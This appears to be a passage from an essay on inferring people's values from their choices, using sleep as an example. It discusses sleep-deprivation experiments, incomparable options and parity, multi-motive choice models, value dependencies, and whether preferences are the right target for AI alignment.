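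The 2019 replication confirmed most of the original findings, but repeating an experiment doesn't test whether its explanation is right. An observer of sleep can make the same mistake by counting how often someone stays up late but not how often they could have gone to bed early. A nurse who has three free evenings a week and stays up late on one of them has chosen to do so a third of the time, not a seventh.

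It is also unclear whether a shortage impairs people's thinking. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 26 effects from 14 studies, was inconclusive about whether having more money improves performance on cognitive tests. If it does, the effect is probably small.

### After a night without sleep

Sleep differs from most goods because going without it affects the next day's choices. In *Sleep Deprivation Alters Effort Discounting but not Delay Discounting of Monetary Rewards*, Libedinsky, Massar and colleagues (2013) tested whether lack of sleep makes people less patient or less willing to make an effort. They measured patience by offering young adults in Singapore either $20 after several months or a smaller amount sooner, and adjusting the smaller amount until the two seemed equally good. They measured willingness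 to make an effort by offering either $20 for typing a number of words backward or less money for no typing.

After a night without sleep, people would give up more money to avoid the typing, but they were no less patient. The patience result came from three experiments, one of which tested each person only once in case people were repeating earlier answers. The effort result came from only 14 people. None of the groups was large enough to rule out a small change in patience, and waiting months for money is quite different from closing a laptop at eleven.

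Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu (2015), in *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, had 29 people choose between certain amounts and gambles, once after a normal night and once after a night awake. Sleep loss didn't detectably change how much they disliked risk or losses. But when they could win money, they relied less on how the gamble's average payoff compared with the certain amount and more on the probability of winning, which was on the screen and didn't have to be calculated as the average payoff did. A person who goes by probability alone may refuse a 25% chance of $30 and take a certain $3, although the gamble is worth $7.50 on average. The people whose reactions slowed the most tended to shift the most towards the easier information.

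An observer who watched only the tired person's choices could therefore overestimate that person's dislike of risk, or mistake their dislike of effort for a low weight on achievement.

Short nights can also feed on themselves. Suppose someone who has had eight hours of sleep finishes the day's work on time and then sleeps seven hours. For each hour of sleep they miss below eight, they put off half an hour of work until the evening, and that half hour comes out of the next night. Then:

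tonight's sleep = 7 − 0.5 × (8 − last night's sleep)

After an eight-hour night, this person sleeps 7 hours, then 6.5, then 6.25, and eventually settles at 6. The formula without floors would give sleep a weight of 0.29 on the first of these nights and 0.25 on the last, though the person's values haven't changed. The loop also makes lasting changes more effective than they first appear. A later start that adds 15 minutes to the first night adds 30 minutes once the nights settle, because each longer night leaves less work for the next evening.

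Neither experiment tested this loop, and both kept people awake all night, which is much more severe than sleeping six hours. Tiredness can also make people fall asleep earlier, which would weaken or reverse the loop. The payments to students in Pittsburgh don't obviously support the loop either. By this formula, the payments' effect would have almost disappeared within five nights of the last payment, but part of it lasted for weeks, so a new habit is a more likely explanation.

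None of this rules out fixed weights. An observer can treat tiredness as part of the situation, as dynamic models of choice do, and count effort as a greater burden on tired days. But then it is unclear which choices reflect the person's considered weights. Most people would presumably trust their rested judgment more. Someone who has slept badly for years may have made very few choices while rested, so their behavior provides little evidence of what that judgment would be.

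### When neither option is better

The discussion so far has assumed that people have weights and that something interferes with them. A philosophical argument about small improvements suggests that people may not have any such weights.

Suppose someone can spend next year either playing in a band that rehearses until midnight or going to bed early and training for a marathon. They know both activities well, think about it for a month, and judge neither year better than the other. Then the band offers to pay them $50. This makes the band a better option than it was, but they still don't judge it better than the marathon. If the two years had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it the better choice. So the band was neither better than the marathon, nor worse, nor equally good.

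The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options, which have no common measure. Ruth Chang thinks such options can still be compared but stand in a fourth relation, called being "on a par". The reasoning can be illustrated with a band so bad that the marathon is clearly better. If the band improves a little at a time, it is hard to believe that one slightly better drummer could make it impossible to compare with the marathon. If no small step can do this, then the good band is also comparable with the marathon.

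Arguments that proceed by small steps are risky, though. One hair can't make the difference between being bald and not, but that doesn't prove that everyone is bald. John Broome has argued that the original puzzle is also a matter of vagueness, which would explain it without a fourth relation. If it is indeterminate whether the band is better than the marathon, an extra $50 may leave it indeterminate, just as one more hair leaves a borderline case borderline.

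Others reply that the person doesn't know which year is better. Someone who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher still won't be able to tell after a worker adds a shovelful of earth to one, but the hills have definite heights. This is plausible for the band and the marathon, because nobody knows exactly how a year will turn out. Chang answers that the puzzle also arises when there is little left to discover, as when someone who has just tried two drinks compares how they taste.

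The ignorance reply seems strongest when more experience would settle the question. A person who has spent several years playing in bands and several running marathons, and still wouldn't change their answer for $50, is better evidence for Raz or Chang. But their hesitation wouldn't show whether the comparison is vague or the two options are on a par, since both views predict it.

### What a compromise reveals without an exchange rate

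All of these views can leave an observer with a range of weights instead of one. Suppose any weight on sleep from 0.25 to 0.35 fits the person's judgment equally well. In the logarithmic formula without floors, their ideal night could then be anything from 6 to 8.4 hours. One day counts as better than another only if it is better under every weight in the range.

This reproduces the puzzle about small improvements. Neither the day with six hours of sleep nor the day with 8.4 hours is better than the other, and adding ten minutes of free time to the first doesn't make it better than the second. The first day would need about 36 more minutes, shared proportionally among all activities, to be better than the second under every weight.

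If a person with a range of weights sleeps six hours, an observer can conclude that 0.25 is in the range. The observer can't conclude that the person would refuse a schedule with eight hours of sleep, or would miss the extra evening time after accepting it. A person with a single weight of 0.25 would mind the change, at least slightly. To tell the two people apart, an observer could offer small bonuses for switching. The person with one weight should switch once the bonus covers a definite loss, while the person with a range may keep their current schedule until the bonus is much larger.

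A range can also look like inconsistency. The person might choose the marathon over the band with the $50, and a week later choose the band without the $50 over the marathon. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the person $50 worse off, and they would fail a consistency test such as GARP. The person can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already turned down, but then their choices depend on their past choices as well as on the available options.

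Choosing might also create the weights. Chang has argued that when options are on a par, people can commit to one and so gain a new reason for it. Someone who joins a band, for example, becomes a musician, and the next year gives up sleep for rehearsals without much hesitation. Those later choices reveal a real weight, but it would be wrong to assume the person already had it when they decided to join.

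A decision might reveal a person's existing exchange rate between two values, or it might create one. In principle, an observer could test this by asking the person about the same trade several times before the decision and several times after it. If the rate already existed, the earlier and later answers should cluster around the same number. If the decision created it, the earlier answers should be scattered and the later ones should agree. But people also like to defend what they have already done, which would make the later answers agree more either way.

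### Several motives taking turns

A person may instead have several complete sets of preferences, with a different one in control at different times. Suppose someone makes these choices about how to spend an evening:

| Available options | Choice |
|---|---|
| Bed or friends | Bed |
| Friends or overtime | Friends |
| Overtime or bed | Overtime |
| All three | Friends |

The first three choices form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them, but two rankings, one for each of two motives, together fit every row. Under one motive, the order is friends, overtime, bed, which accounts for the last three rows. Under the other, it is bed, friends, overtime, which accounts for the first row.

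In 2002, Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler studied explanations of this kind, in which each choice is the best one according to at least one of several rankings. With enough rankings, such an explanation can fit any pattern of choices. An observer can invent a motive for each option that ranks it first, then attribute whatever the person picks to the matching motive. The three proved that one fewer motive than the number of options is always enough.

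With three options, there are 24 possible ways to choose from the three pairs and the full set. Only six of them fit a single ranking, but two rankings are enough to account for any of the 24. An observer therefore learns nothing about the person in the example from the fact that two motives fit, because two motives would have fitted any other answers. With ten options, an observer would learn something if two motives were enough, because most possible patterns of choice need many more. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler showed that as the number of options grows, nearly all patterns need the maximum number of motives.

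Motives can also act together instead of taking turns. If they always combined in the same weighted sum, they would produce a single ranking, and the circle in the table couldn't arise. Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen therefore studied rules in which the combination depends on which options are available. For example, rest might count for more when the options differ greatly in how restful they are. They found that a broad class of such models can also explain any behavior if the number of motives is unlimited. Under one further assumption, explaining a person's choices takes at most about five motives for each departure from consistent choice.

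Such models become testable when something observable determines which motive governs a choice. This could be the time of day, as in the conflict between a noon plan and a late-night choice, or how tired the person is. If a person chose friends over bed whenever they had slept at least seven hours, and bed over friends whenever they hadn't, a two-motive model would predict choices on evenings that the observer hadn't used to fit it. Without such a rule, the observer can name the motive only after seeing the choice.

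If motives do take turns, asking for a weight on sleep may be a mistake. Someone might consider only work from Monday to Friday and only rest at the weekend, and so sleep five hours a night on weekdays and nine at the weekend. The average is just over six hours, but the weight it implies describes neither motive. It also doesn't show how much work this person would give up for sleep when both are at stake, because they may never weigh one against the other.

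### Inferring values from other values

Some instability may come from assigning weights to activities rather than to people's reasons for doing them. A weight on sleep can change from week to week while the reasons for sleeping stay the same. For example, someone who cares about doing well at work may sleep more before an important presentation and less before a quiet Friday.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that values support one another in this way, and that an observer can use the connections to infer values that a person has never shown in their behavior. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and other things that nearly everyone values. Statistics on other people's choices can predict what music someone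 will like, but they are less useful for highly personal situations and useless for events that have never happened.

In de Font-Reaulx's proposal, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

value of an early night = its value for its own sake + (expected value of tomorrow after an early night − expected value of tomorrow after a late one)

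Suppose a good day is worth 10 to someone and a bad day 0. They believe a good day has an 80% chance after an early night and a 50% chance after a late one. An early night is then worth 8 − 5 = 3 as a means to a good day. If they also value the sleep itself at 1, the total is 4. An observer who knew how much they valued good days and what they believed about sleep could calculate the 3 without seeing when they went to bed.

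This could help with some problems that bedtimes leave unsolved. If the person believed that a late night lowered the chance of a good day only to 75%, an early night would be worth 0.5 to them as a means to a good day. An observer who knew this could tell that they were misinformed rather than indifferent to good days. If the person knew the facts, valued an early night at 4 and an episode at 2, and still watched the episode, temptation would explain the choice better than a low weight on sleep.

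De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning has missed how some of a person's desires depend on others, because it represents everything the person wants with one function. Such a function can record that someone values both getting vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that they want the vaccination because it helps them avoid the flu. An algorithm might therefore infer that they find vaccinations rewarding in themselves.

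The proposal needs a lot of information that is hard to get. The observer must know what people believe, and someone may value a good day without a clear idea of how sleep affects it. De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience strongly supports the view that people calculate expected values, but people who choose a worse-paid task because it looks urgent don't seem to be doing this well. A person may also want an end but feel no desire for the means.

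More importantly, connections between values can't determine the relative weights of the most basic ones. If someone values health and friendship each for its own sake, no further value explains how much of one they would give up for the other. The band and the marathon may be a conflict of this kind. Knowing that a value depends on a mistake also doesn't determine whether an AI system should act on it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open, for example, what the system should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe it is harmless.

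### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. In their view, preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and a single utility function can't represent values that can't be measured against each other. They add that people build their preferences from their values and reasons, so an algorithm that learns only the preferences misses those values and reasons. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

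For the person who sleeps six hours, an assistant of this kind might follow the standards of a good secretary, who mentions that a meeting at seven leaves little time to sleep, offers to move it, and then does as asked. It wouldn't try to compute a weight on sleep, or need to know whether the person has an exchange rate between sleep and work. Those standards would also make it harder to justify hiding the late episodes based on an inferred weight that might be wrong.

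But a good secretary also has to know what the person wants. If one of two meetings has to move, the secretary needs some idea of which matters more to that person. Standards for a role reduce how much an assistant must infer, but they don't remove the need.

Someone who wants to keep preferences as the target can also use a range of weights, which doesn't assume that preferences are complete. An assistant could then act when every weight in the range favors the same option and ask the person otherwise. This answers the objection that some values can't be measured against each other, but not the objection that preferences leave out people's reasons. Those reasons matter most when circumstances change. An assistant that knows only that someone prefers six hours of sleep can't tell whether they would still prefer it after leaving the band.

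Choosing the standards is also difficult. A doctor might expect a sleep assistant to push for seven hours of sleep, an employer might expect it to put the early shift first, and the person using it might want it to do neither. To reach the agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope for, people would have to weigh health against work and personal freedom. They would be negotiating the same trade-offs that an observer was trying to infer, with the advantage that the person who has to live with the result could take part.
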